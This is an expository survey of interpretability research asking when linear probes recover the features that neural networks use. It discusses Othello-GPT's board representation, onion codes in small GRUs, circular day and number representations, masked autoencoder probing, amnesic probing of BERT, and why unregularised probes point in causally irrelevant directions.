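Saurez and colleagues make a stronger claim than Elhage and colleagues. They argue that linear probes succeed because a transformer's architecture requires linear structure. They focus on two linear interfaces, the unembedding matrix and the product W_O W_V. By their theorem, if the model decodes a feature through such an interface, the part of the activations relevant to that feature lies in the same subspace in every context. For example, "I went to Paris" and "I visited Marseille" would both express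 France in the same subspace. For a yes-or-no feature, that subspace is a single direction.

The theorem applies only to "communicable" features, and the definition of that term includes linear decodability. A feature f is communicable if different contexts can share the same value of f and there is a vector φ such that

φᵀW h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c.

Here W is the interface, h(c) is the activation vector in context c, and g assigns a number to each value of the feature. The left side is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights w = Wᵀφ, so the definition already assumes that a linear readout recovers the feature.

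The proof follows quickly from this assumption. If two contexts have the same feature value, their weighted sums are equal, so

w·[h(c₁) − h(c₂)] = 0.

The two vectors can differ only at right angles to w, and the part that carries the feature lies along w. This holds for any feature that a linear readout can recover, but the theorem does not prove that every feature a network uses is linear. If an MLP reads the XOR of two directions, that XOR is not communicable at the layer before the MLP, so the theorem does not apply to it there. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features that operate through nonlinear gating, such as the queries and keys of attention, may behave differently. Their conclusion that transformers are "interpretable by design" is broader than the theorem supports.

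As written, the definition also allows g to be 0 for every feature value, in which case φ = 0 satisfies the equation for any feature. Saurez and colleagues presumably intend g to assign a different number to each feature value, since they describe the feature as recoverable. The condition is then very strict, because the weighted sum must be identical in all contexts that share a feature value, and a probe with 95 per cent accuracy does not establish this. They later allow a feature's strength to vary between contexts, which is more realistic but fits poorly with the exact equality in the definition.

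Their tests on language models better support a more limited claim, that many features have similar directions in different contexts. Without any training, they used the activations for a class name, such as "France", as a direction for classifying descriptions that don't contain the name, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, the best attention head classified 84 per cent of animals correctly among six classes and 83 per cent of countries among five, but the best head for six emotions reached only 52 per cent. In the much smaller GPT-2 Small, the best head reached 25 per cent on animals, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Reporting the best of many heads inflates these scores somewhat, but not enough to explain the highest ones.

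### Replacing the linear output

Saurez and colleagues also tested a network without a linear interface at the output. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, so that 3 divided by 5 is 20 because 5 × 20 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. They replaced the usual linear unembedding with an MLP. They also trained a linear probe on the hidden states that the MLP received, without letting the probe's training affect the network.

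The MLP head reached about 95 per cent accuracy on validation data, but the linear probe reached only about 20 per cent. The probe's accuracy was still well above the 1 per cent expected from guessing among 97 answers, so some of the information was linearly decodable. Most of the head's success, however, depended on information that the probe could not decode, so the probe's score alone would badly underestimate how much information the head uses.

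In some runs with other random starting weights, the network's embeddings instead formed a circle, and the linear probe succeeded as well. A circle suits this task because every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, and division subtracts one exponent from another. If the numbers lie around a circle in order of their exponents, division becomes a rotation.

A circle also makes the answer linearly readable. Suppose that the hidden state holds the answer as a point (cos θ, sin θ), and that candidate answer k belongs at the angle θₖ. A linear readout can give the candidate the score

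cos θₖ cos θ + sin θₖ sin θ = cos(θ − θₖ),

which is highest for the correct answer. Two dimensions are enough in principle to distinguish all 96 nonzero answers. The margin is thin, since an adjacent answer scores 0.998 when the correct one scores 1, but combining several circles with different orderings can widen it.

The experiment shows that a network with a nonlinear reader can solve the task without putting the answer in linear form. Saurez and colleagues also take it to support their claim that a linear reader requires that form. At the output, this claim needs no experiment, because a linear probe on the states a linear head reads could copy the head's weights and match its accuracy. Saurez and colleagues describe only runs with an MLP head and do not say how many, so their description does not show how often the nonlinear solution appears.

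The result matters for ordinary transformers because MLPs read their middle layers too. Training could leave a feature there in a form that the next MLP can extract but a linear probe cannot. The comparison is imperfect because the toy network's states affected the output only through its MLP head. In an ordinary transformer, attention heads and the unembedding also read the middle layers' activations, which further favors keeping some features linear.

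### The limits of proofs about the last layer

Other theoretical work explains why linear features arise without including linear decodability in the definition of a feature, but it covers only one part of the network. Lee and colleagues discuss two influential examples from 2024. Park and colleagues studied concepts defined by pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen". They showed how three ideas of linear representation fit together: the differences between the pairs share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector to the activations can change it. Jiang and colleagues analysed how training with a softmax and cross-entropy promotes linear structure. Both groups define the model by

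P(y|x) = softmax(e(x)·u(y)),

where x is the text so far, y is a possible next token, e(x) is the activation vector and u(y) is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Lee and colleagues point out that this formula describes only the activations immediately before the unembedding. The formal guarantees therefore apply to the last layer and not to the layers before it.

The same restriction affects the modular division experiment. Saurez and colleagues present it as a test of their explanation against that of Jiang and colleagues, who attribute linear structure to the training process. But the experiment removed the linear output that Jiang and colleagues assume, so the nonlinear solutions do not contradict their analysis.

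Researchers usually probe middle layers, where experiments often find the clearest linear structure. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which linear probes and interventions for sentiment worked best in the middle of the network and less well towards the end. In a 28-layer model, linear probes and interventions worked best at the 15th layer for a range of features, including hallucination and refusal. Probes for places and dates stopped improving about halfway through the network. Lee and colleagues treat this gap between theory and experiment as an open problem. The inner-product reply applies to middle layers, since their neurons also compute weighted sums, but it does not predict that linear structure weakens near the output.

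Researchers have found features in nonlinear form most often in the last layer, according to the same survey. This is consistent with the proofs, because a linear unembedding constrains only the information that the model reads out to choose the next token. The last layer can also contain other information, which the unembedding does not require to be linear.

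## Can a network use a feature that a linear probe misses?

The modular-division network passed its answer to an MLP in a form that a linear probe mostly could not decode, but only after researchers replaced the network's usual output layer. Networks with ordinary linear outputs can also use features that a linear probe misses. To show this, a researcher needs a poor linear-probe score and evidence that the network uses the feature. The best-known example had both, but the poor score depended on how the researchers labelled the feature.

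### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-tile board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves such as A4 and H6, with no information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. A version trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, had an error rate of 0.02 per cent, so memorised games can't explain the model's accuracy.

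Which moves are legal in Othello depends on where the discs are, so Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of tiles at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent for an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, an MLP with one hidden layer, misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe misclassified at least 25 per cent on the untrained network, so the probe was not simply working out the board from the moves by itself.

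Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information. They chose a tile, adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output for that tile changed to a different state, and let the network continue. They compared the edited board's N legal moves with the network's top N predictions, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The edits worked equally well on boards that could never occur in a real game. Li and colleagues concluded that the network uses a board representation that appears to be nonlinear "in an essential way".

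A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, who follow the same rules, so the next move depends on whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, not on whether it is black. Nanda and colleagues labelled that player's discs "mine" and the opponent's "yours". The table gives each probe's accuracy in per cent.

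| Probe | Labels | First layer measured | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

The original labels recorded whether a disc was black or white, but the linear feature was whether it was "mine" or "yours". A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so its colour is an XOR of the linear feature and whose turn it is. An MLP can compute an XOR, but a linear probe cannot.

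This also explains why the linear probes scored about 75 per cent. About 53 per cent of the tiles in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that identified every empty tile and got the colour of half the discs right would score 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 per cent. A linear probe fitted only to black's turns should have done far better, because "black" and "mine" are then the same label.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses the new feature by adding a tile's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the nonlinear edits. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02. They also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, as expected if the network tracks ownership. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported a similar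 linear representation and found that a linear probe succeeds even in a single-layer Othello-GPT.

Li and colleagues' experiment showed that the network uses the board state, but not whether it labels discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Changing a disc from black to white on black's turn also changes it from "mine" to "yours", so a successful edit is consistent with either set of labels.

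### Tokens stored by scale

Relabelling does not seem to help the linear probe in a case that Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and keep a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. After the last token, the state has to contain the whole sequence, because the network has no other record of it. As the network repeats the sequence, it receives each token it produces as its next input. Networks with states of 48 to 1,024 dimensions all learned the task with at least 95 per cent accuracy.

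In the largest networks Csordás and colleagues studied, each position in the sequence had its own subspace of the state, as they had expected. But the smallest networks stored every position in the same directions at different scales. The networks were GRUs, which use gates to control how much of each new input enters the state. In the small networks, the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

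A version with one unit and two symbols shows why a linear probe fails. Let each token be 1 or −1 and let the state be

h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃.

The eight possible sequences then give eight different states.

| h | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.56 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1.24 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −0.76 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.44 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.44 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.76 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.24 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
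| 1.56 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A threshold at 0 is enough to read the first token from h, but no single threshold can read the second, because its value changes three times as h increases. The third token's value changes seven times. With nine tokens, the last would change 511 times, so even a nonlinear probe would need many hidden neurons to read it in one step. Decoding the tokens in sequence is much easier, because once x₁ is known, the decoder can subtract its contribution from h, and the sign of the remainder is x₂. The GRU can do this because it receives its own previous output.

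Csordás and colleagues tested the two kinds of code by trying to replace one token in the stored sequence. For the linear intervention, they learned a subspace for each position and copied its contents from another run of the network. A second version did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. For the onion intervention, they instead added the difference between learned vectors for the new and old tokens, scaled by an amount that depended on the position. An intervention succeeded if the network then repeated the sequence with the intended replacement. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

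| Dimensions of the state | Linear, single tokens | Linear, pairs | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The onion intervention also works on the largest networks, whose positions do have separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues think this is because those networks' gates also close in order, which a mixture of scales can imitate. The intervention's success alone therefore doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. In the small networks, the evidence for an onion code is that the onion intervention works where both linear interventions fail.

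Probe results were consistent with this. On networks with 64 dimensions, a linear probe recovered 1 per cent of sequences and an MLP probe 4 per cent, while a probe that decoded and removed one token at a time recovered 97 per cent. These scores must be for whole sequences, since guessing a single token would be right 3 per cent of the time, so the linear probe may still have read some individual tokens. The MLP's failure shows that nonlinear probes can't be treated as a single category. An MLP with one hidden layer was enough for Othello-GPT but recovered little here, because this code has to be decoded in several steps in order.

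Networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence could not peel off tokens in the same way, and they learned a different code. A linear probe recovered 89 per cent of their sequences. Since 64 dimensions were enough for a mostly linear code, the shortage of space does not by itself explain the onion code. The code a network learned depended on how it could read the sequence back.

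Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that an onion code works well for reading items in a fixed order but not for looking up an arbitrary item, and that they found it only in small GRUs. They suspect that transformers could learn a similar code, because transformers also represent many features in relatively few dimensions, but they did not test this. Lee and colleagues' 2026 survey lists no other example.

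### Days on a circle

A linear probe can also succeed at predicting one property of a feature and fail at predicting another. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle in calendar order, and represent the months the same way. They found these circles by grouping similar directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions.

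To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, although it has the circles too. In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations to

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)),

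where k is the number of the starting day. They then moved the activations to the point for a different day and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with activations from a problem about the new day. When they moved the activations to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

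A linear classifier that receives only the circle's two coordinates can identify any single point, as with the circle of answers in the modular-division network. Along Monday's direction, for example, a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday, which scores 1, from its neighbours, which score 0.62. The classifier can also identify the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are adjacent and a straight line can separate them from the other five days.

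The same classifier can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so the days on one side of it are always consecutive. The classifier can get at most five of the seven days right, for example by answering "yes" from Monday to Friday. It can learn only 44 of the 128 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the seven days. An MLP could learn all 128 by detecting the individual days and adding the results.

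This limit applies to the circle but not necessarily to the full activations. If the vectors for the seven days also differ in other directions and together span six dimensions, a linear probe can learn any labeling of the days. A probe on the whole residual stream might therefore separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days using directions that a component that reads only the circle does not receive.

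Researchers disagree on whether to call such features nonlinear. Lee and colleagues list them as counterexamples to the claim that all features are linear directions. Engels and colleagues call them linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but not in the sense that each has a single direction. For probing, the choice of labels matters more than this dispute, because a linear classifier on the same circle can be perfect for "Monday" and poor for "Monday, Wednesday or Friday".

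Later work has revised the interpretation of the circle. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activations slightly towards the next day, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change outside the plane of the circle, in the direction that distinguishes late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

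Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is better described as seven separate states than as a continuous ring, though they say this may not apply to concepts that vary continuously, such as colour. They also cite 2026 research by Feucht and colleagues showing that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle for the calculation. This is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, because changing the point on the circle may change which day the model starts from, while the model adds the days by some method other than rotation.

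### Curves that make more questions linear

A linear probe can read more properties from a curve that bends in more dimensions. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Kantamneni and Tegmark of how three mid-sized language models represent whole numbers. The numbers lie on a generalised helix, a curve that combines circular motions with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Activation patching, which replaces activations with those from a different problem, showed that the helix plays a causal role in addition and subtraction.

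Suppose that a model represented numbers only by their position along a straight line. A linear probe could tell whether a number is above 50 but not whether it is even, because the answer alternates from one number to the next. The component with period 2 changes this. It can take the form

cos(πn), which is 1 for even n and −1 for odd n,

so a linear probe can read whether n is even with a single threshold. The components with periods 5 and 10 similarly help it to read the last digit.

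Language models also use curves to track the length of a line of text. According to the same paper, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far on a curve in a few dimensions, and twists the curve to estimate how close the line is to its limit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) explains the curve's ripples as a compromise between a straight line, which takes up only one dimension but makes neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for every count, which would take up too many dimensions. Many attention heads each contribute part of the curvature, because no single head can produce enough variation. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an ideal helix fitted to another model's character counts was an approximation that captured 69 per cent of the variance.

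Linear regression is a strict test of whether a model represents a count along a rippled curve. A weighted sum of the activations may rise and fall as the count increases, even when it separates a narrow range of counts from the rest very well. A neuron with a threshold can use that sum to detect the range, so a researcher who trained only a linear regression could underestimate what the neuron can read from the same activations.

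### Linear probes and fine-tuning in vision models

Engineers often use linear probes to compare vision models, because a good pretrained model should make objects easy to classify. Here a classifier added later, rather than part of the original network, reads the feature, and the categories it has to recognise determine that feature in advance. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that linear probes can be a poor guide to how well a more flexible classifier will do.

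A masked autoencoder learns by reconstructing pictures that are mostly hidden. Kaiming He and colleagues hid 75 per cent of the patches in each picture, passed the rest through a transformer called the encoder, and trained a smaller network, the decoder, to fill in the missing pixels. They then discarded the decoder and tested how well the encoder's activations supported classification on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. In one test, they trained a linear probe on the last layer. In others, they also fine-tuned some of the encoder's 24 blocks, which means retraining them for the new task.

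| Part of the encoder retrained | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None (linear probe) | 73.5 |
| The MLP in the last block | 79.1 |
| The last block | 81.0 |
| All 24 blocks | 84.9 |

Retraining one MLP raised accuracy by 5.6 points, which suggests that much of the information about the categories was in a form that an MLP could extract but a linear probe could not. Kaiming He and colleagues say the masked autoencoder learns strong nonlinear features. MoCo v3, which learns by matching different views of the same picture, did better than the masked autoencoder with a linear probe but worse whenever they retrained one or more blocks. With four blocks retrained, it was 2.6 points behind.

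A similar reversal appears in smaller models, all of one standard size. *Stare at What You See* (2022) collected the linear scores below from earlier papers, and the fine-tuning scores come from He and colleagues. DINO is another method that learns from different views, and BEiT predicts coded versions of hidden patches.

| Pretraining method | Linear probe (per cent) | All blocks retrained (per cent) |
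|---|---|---|
| DINO | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 83.2 |
| Masked autoencoder | 68.0 | 83.6 |
| BEiT | 56.7 | 83.2 |

The linear scores span more than 20 points and the fine-tuning scores span less than one, so the exact order in the last column means little. But BEiT and MoCo v3 are equal after fine-tuning, and a researcher who relied on the linear scores would expect BEiT to be far worse. The differences between methods are clearer in larger models and on other tasks. In object detection, for example, the larger masked autoencoder scored 53.3 on the standard measure and MoCo v3 scored 49.3.

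The design of a masked autoencoder can also affect linear probe accuracy much more than fine-tuned accuracy. When He and colleagues increased the decoder from one block to eight, linear probe accuracy rose from 65.5 to 73.5 per cent, while accuracy after full fine-tuning rose only from 84.8 to 84.9 per cent. They attribute this to the last layers of an autoencoder specialising in reconstruction. A deeper decoder does more of the reconstruction, so the encoder's last layers stay more abstract. Fine-tuning can adapt those layers to the new task with either decoder.

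Fine-tuning is an imperfect test of the original activations, though, because the more blocks are retrained, the more of the recognition they can do themselves. Training the whole network from scratch already gave 82.5 per cent, so the score of 84.9 after full fine-tuning shows that pretraining helps, but not that the pretrained activations already had the categories in an accessible form. The experiment with one MLP is better evidence of that, because everything before the MLP stayed fixed and was its only source of information about the picture. However, that MLP takes its input from slightly earlier in the network than the linear probe does.

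*Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners* (2022) reported the same pattern for a method that combines reconstruction with matching views. MoCo v3 again did better with a linear probe, but the combined method was 3.8 points ahead after retraining one block. But predicting hidden patches does not always lead to low linear scores. The method in *Stare at What You See*, which masks pictures without reconstructing them, reached 79.9 per cent with a linear probe. These comparisons cover models from 2021 and 2022 and do not establish how well linear scores rank newer ones.

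### Nonlinear code or wrong label?

Othello-GPT and the small GRUs both used information that linear probes failed to find, but only the GRUs seem to have stored it in a nonlinear form. Linear probes worked on Othello-GPT once Nanda and colleagues found better labels. Those labels had a meaning in the game, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert them into colours. If labels did not have to be meaningful in some such way, a search for better ones would always succeed, because a linear probe can read any weighted sum of the activations.

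To check for a labelling problem, one can divide the data by a second variable, such as whose turn it is, and fit a separate linear probe to each part. If the probes succeed, and the direction for "black" on black's turn is the same as the direction for "white" on white's turn, the colour is probably a combination of two simpler features. Dividing the data also makes the onion code linear, since a threshold at h = 1 reads x₂ among sequences that begin with x₁ = 1. But reading the fifth token this way could require separate thresholds for each of the 810,000 combinations of the first four. A bad label and a nonlinear code therefore differ partly in how many parts the data must be divided into. Dividing by whose turn it is gives only two parts, but the number for the onion code grows with every token.

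Interventions can also help researchers choose between two sets of labels if the labels imply different results. Adding a direction that means "mine" should make a disc black on black's turn and white on white's turn, whereas adding one that means "black" should make it black on both. Nanda and colleagues defined their directions relative to the player about to move, and the low error after their edits would be hard to explain if the directions represented fixed colours.

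A failed linear probe is weak evidence for a nonlinear code unless researchers can also describe the code. Li and colleagues inferred a nonlinear code because linear probes failed under a single set of labels. Csordás and colleagues described how the small networks stored each token, used that description to replace tokens successfully, and explained how the gates produced the code. Lee and colleagues argue that calling a feature linear is well defined only for a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. The same must be true of calling a feature nonlinear.

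Changing the label is reasonable when the aim is to discover what a network represents, but not when a particular readout has to recover a particular feature. Discovering that "mine" is linearly readable doesn't help a linear classifier identify black discs in Othello, because the classifier still can't combine ownership with whose turn it is. Likewise, an engineer who needs ImageNet categories from a masked autoencoder can't switch to labels that suit its activations better, and has to add a more flexible classifier instead.

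## Can a linear probe find a feature that the network does not use?

A linear probe can predict a feature accurately even when the network does not use it. This is the opposite of the error with Othello-GPT and the small GRUs, where linear probes missed information the networks were using. The probe needs only a statistical relationship between the activations and the label. The network may use a different feature that correlates with the labeled one, or an earlier layer may have used the feature, which then remains in the activations. The probe may also rely on very small variations in the activations that do not affect later layers.

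### Features that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on tasks for which a chosen feature was useless, then probed for that feature. In their main task, the network read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. To make tense useless, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

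The probe decoded tense about equally well whether the network had been trained only on past-tense sentences or on a mix of tenses. In a recurrent network that averages its states over the words of a sentence, the probe was right 82.8 per cent of the time after past-tense training and 82.9 per cent after mixed training, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy fell to about 63 per cent but was still almost the same for both kinds of training.

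Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the network had to classify whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. In one version, they inserted the letter c at a random position in half of the strings, regardless of the answer. A probe still detected whether a string contained a c well above chance. The probe was less accurate on networks with fewer hidden units, although these networks solved the task just as well, so a network may keep irrelevant information partly because it has spare capacity.

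The probes in these experiments were MLPs with 200 hidden units, so the results do not show how much a linear probe would have found. They also leave open whether the network used the feature, because they show only that it did not need it. A network's answers could depend slightly on the letter c even though this never helps. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the answers change.

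### Removing a feature from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed features from BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them. They first trained a linear probe for a feature, such as part of speech. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, then replacing the activations h with

h − (w·h)w

removes everything that the probe reads. A new probe may still find the feature in other directions, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the procedure until no linear probe did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed what remained of the last layer's activations to BERT's output layer and measured how well it predicted words.

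Removing many directions could damage the predictions regardless of what those directions contain, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in per cent, on words that were present in its input. Before any removal, this accuracy was about 94 per cent.

| Feature | Most common label | Linear probe | Directions removed | Words, feature removed | Words, random removal |
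|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did no harm. Removing parts of speech did far more damage than the random control. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing 738 of the 768 activation dimensions at random did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal across the six features they studied, though six is too few to rule one out.

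The results changed slightly when BERT had to predict hidden words, as it does in training. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2. Random removal lowered it only to 57.5 and 57.3, respectively. Phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process them there, in which case much of what a probe finds about them in the last layer would be left over from that processing.

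*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* reports a clearer case, in vision transformers that count objects, of information that remains after the network has stopped using it. Probes could still read the count from the object tokens in the last layer, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer changed the network's answer. Replacing them in the middle layers did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there.

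*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) cites evidence that repeated projection, the removal method used in the original experiment, removes other information along with the target. Repeated projection removed 264 directions to erase 12 parts of speech, whereas mean projection, a newer method, removes one direction per class. BERT may therefore rely on parts of speech less than the original experiment suggested. The loss of other information does not explain the result for phrase boundaries, because removing too much should make damage more likely.

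In earlier layers, the method can remove too little. It leaves any nonlinear trace of a feature in place, and later layers may be able to rebuild the feature from that trace. Elazar and colleagues found that probe accuracy sometimes rose again in the layers after a removal. The network may therefore still be using a feature even if removing it from an early layer has no effect.

### Decoder weights and activation patterns

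Even when a network uses a feature, a probe's weights may not show where or how. Neuroscientists recognised this problem before it was a concern in machine learning. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) pointed out that a decoder can give large weights to measurement channels whose activity is statistically independent of the brain process under study, as in the earlier example of two voxels with shared noise.

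They distinguish a decoder's weights from an activation pattern, which describes how each channel changes with the feature. They also give a way to convert the first into the second. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses this conversion to find which cortical areas contributed to its decoders. For a single feature, the pattern is

a = Σw / Var(w·x),

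where w is the decoder's weights, x is the activity and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activity.

In the two-voxel example, voxel 1 records s + n and voxel 2 records only n. Let the signal s have variance 1, and let the noise n be independent of it with variance v. Multiplying the decoder's weights, (1, −1), by the covariance matrix gives

Σw = (1 + v − v, v − v) = (1, 0).

The variance of the decoder's output is 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0). It correctly shows that voxel 2 carries no signal.

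The difference matters in artificial networks because researchers often test a feature by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations. Suppose the two voxels are units in a network, and the next unit computes x₁ + x₂, which equals s + 2n. This unit uses the signal, since its output rises with s. But adding any multiple of (1, −1) leaves x₁ + x₂ unchanged, so a researcher who steered with the probe's weights would wrongly conclude that the unit ignores s. Adding a multiple of the pattern (1, 0) would change the unit's output.

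### Why unregularised probes choose quiet directions

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that this problem can be severe for probes that predict a number, such as a year of birth. They compare ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared prediction error, with ridge regression, which also penalises large weights. To analyse the two, they describe the activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. The weight on each component is then

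w = c / (σ² + λ/n),

where c is the covariance between that component and the feature, σ² is the component's variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. Ordinary least squares has λ = 0.

In a finite sample, a component unrelated to the feature still has some covariance with it by chance. If the feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the component has a standard deviation of σ, this covariance is typically about σ/√n, so ordinary least squares gives the component a weight of about 1/(σ√n). With 8,000 examples, the weight is about 0.011 when σ is 1 and about 1.1 when σ is 0.01. A ridge penalty shrinks the weight by a larger factor when σ is smaller, so a penalty of 10,000 reduces these weights to about 0.005 and 0.00009.

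A large weight on a component that varies little may barely affect a probe's predictions and still determine the direction of its weight vector. Suppose the network reads a feature from a component with a standard deviation of 2, and the probe gives that component a weight of 0.5. The probe also gives a weight of 5 to an irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.01. The first component varies the prediction by about 1 and the second by only 0.05, but the second accounts for 99 per cent of the squared weight. If a researcher replaces the activation along the probe's direction with its value from another input, the component that the network reads will move only about 1 per cent of the way to its own value on that input.

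Emneby and colleagues tested the theory on two models. The first was a four-layer transformer that had learned to predict symbols generated by a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, the model had to track how likely each state was, and the correct prediction for any set of these probabilities is known exactly. The probe had to recover the probabilities from the activations for every sequence of up to eight symbols.

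The second was Llama-2-7B, a language model. The researchers gave it 8,000 prompts that ended with a person's name and "was born in 19", and probed the eighth layer for the year of birth. They then replaced the part of one person's activations along the probe's direction with the corresponding part from another person's. If the first person was born in the 1920s and the second in the 1980s, the model's predicted digit for the decade should move from 2 towards 8.

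As a reference, they also used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions by trying such interventions and keeping the directions that have the right effect on the output. The table gives mean squared errors and each result's angle from the DAS direction or, in the toy model, from the plane that DAS found.

| Model | Method | Decoding error | Intervention error | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
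| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both models, the least-squares probe decoded the feature best but was useless for intervention. On Llama, its error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probes had an advantage because Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the lowest intervention error. But they chose among only about a dozen probes, each fitted purely to decode the feature. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so an angle of 26 degrees is unlikely to be luck.

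The least-squares probe on Llama spread its weight over many components, so some combination of them might still have had a causal effect. Emneby and colleagues ran DAS on the 100 components with the largest weights, which held about 35 per cent of the squared weight, and found no direction with a causal effect.

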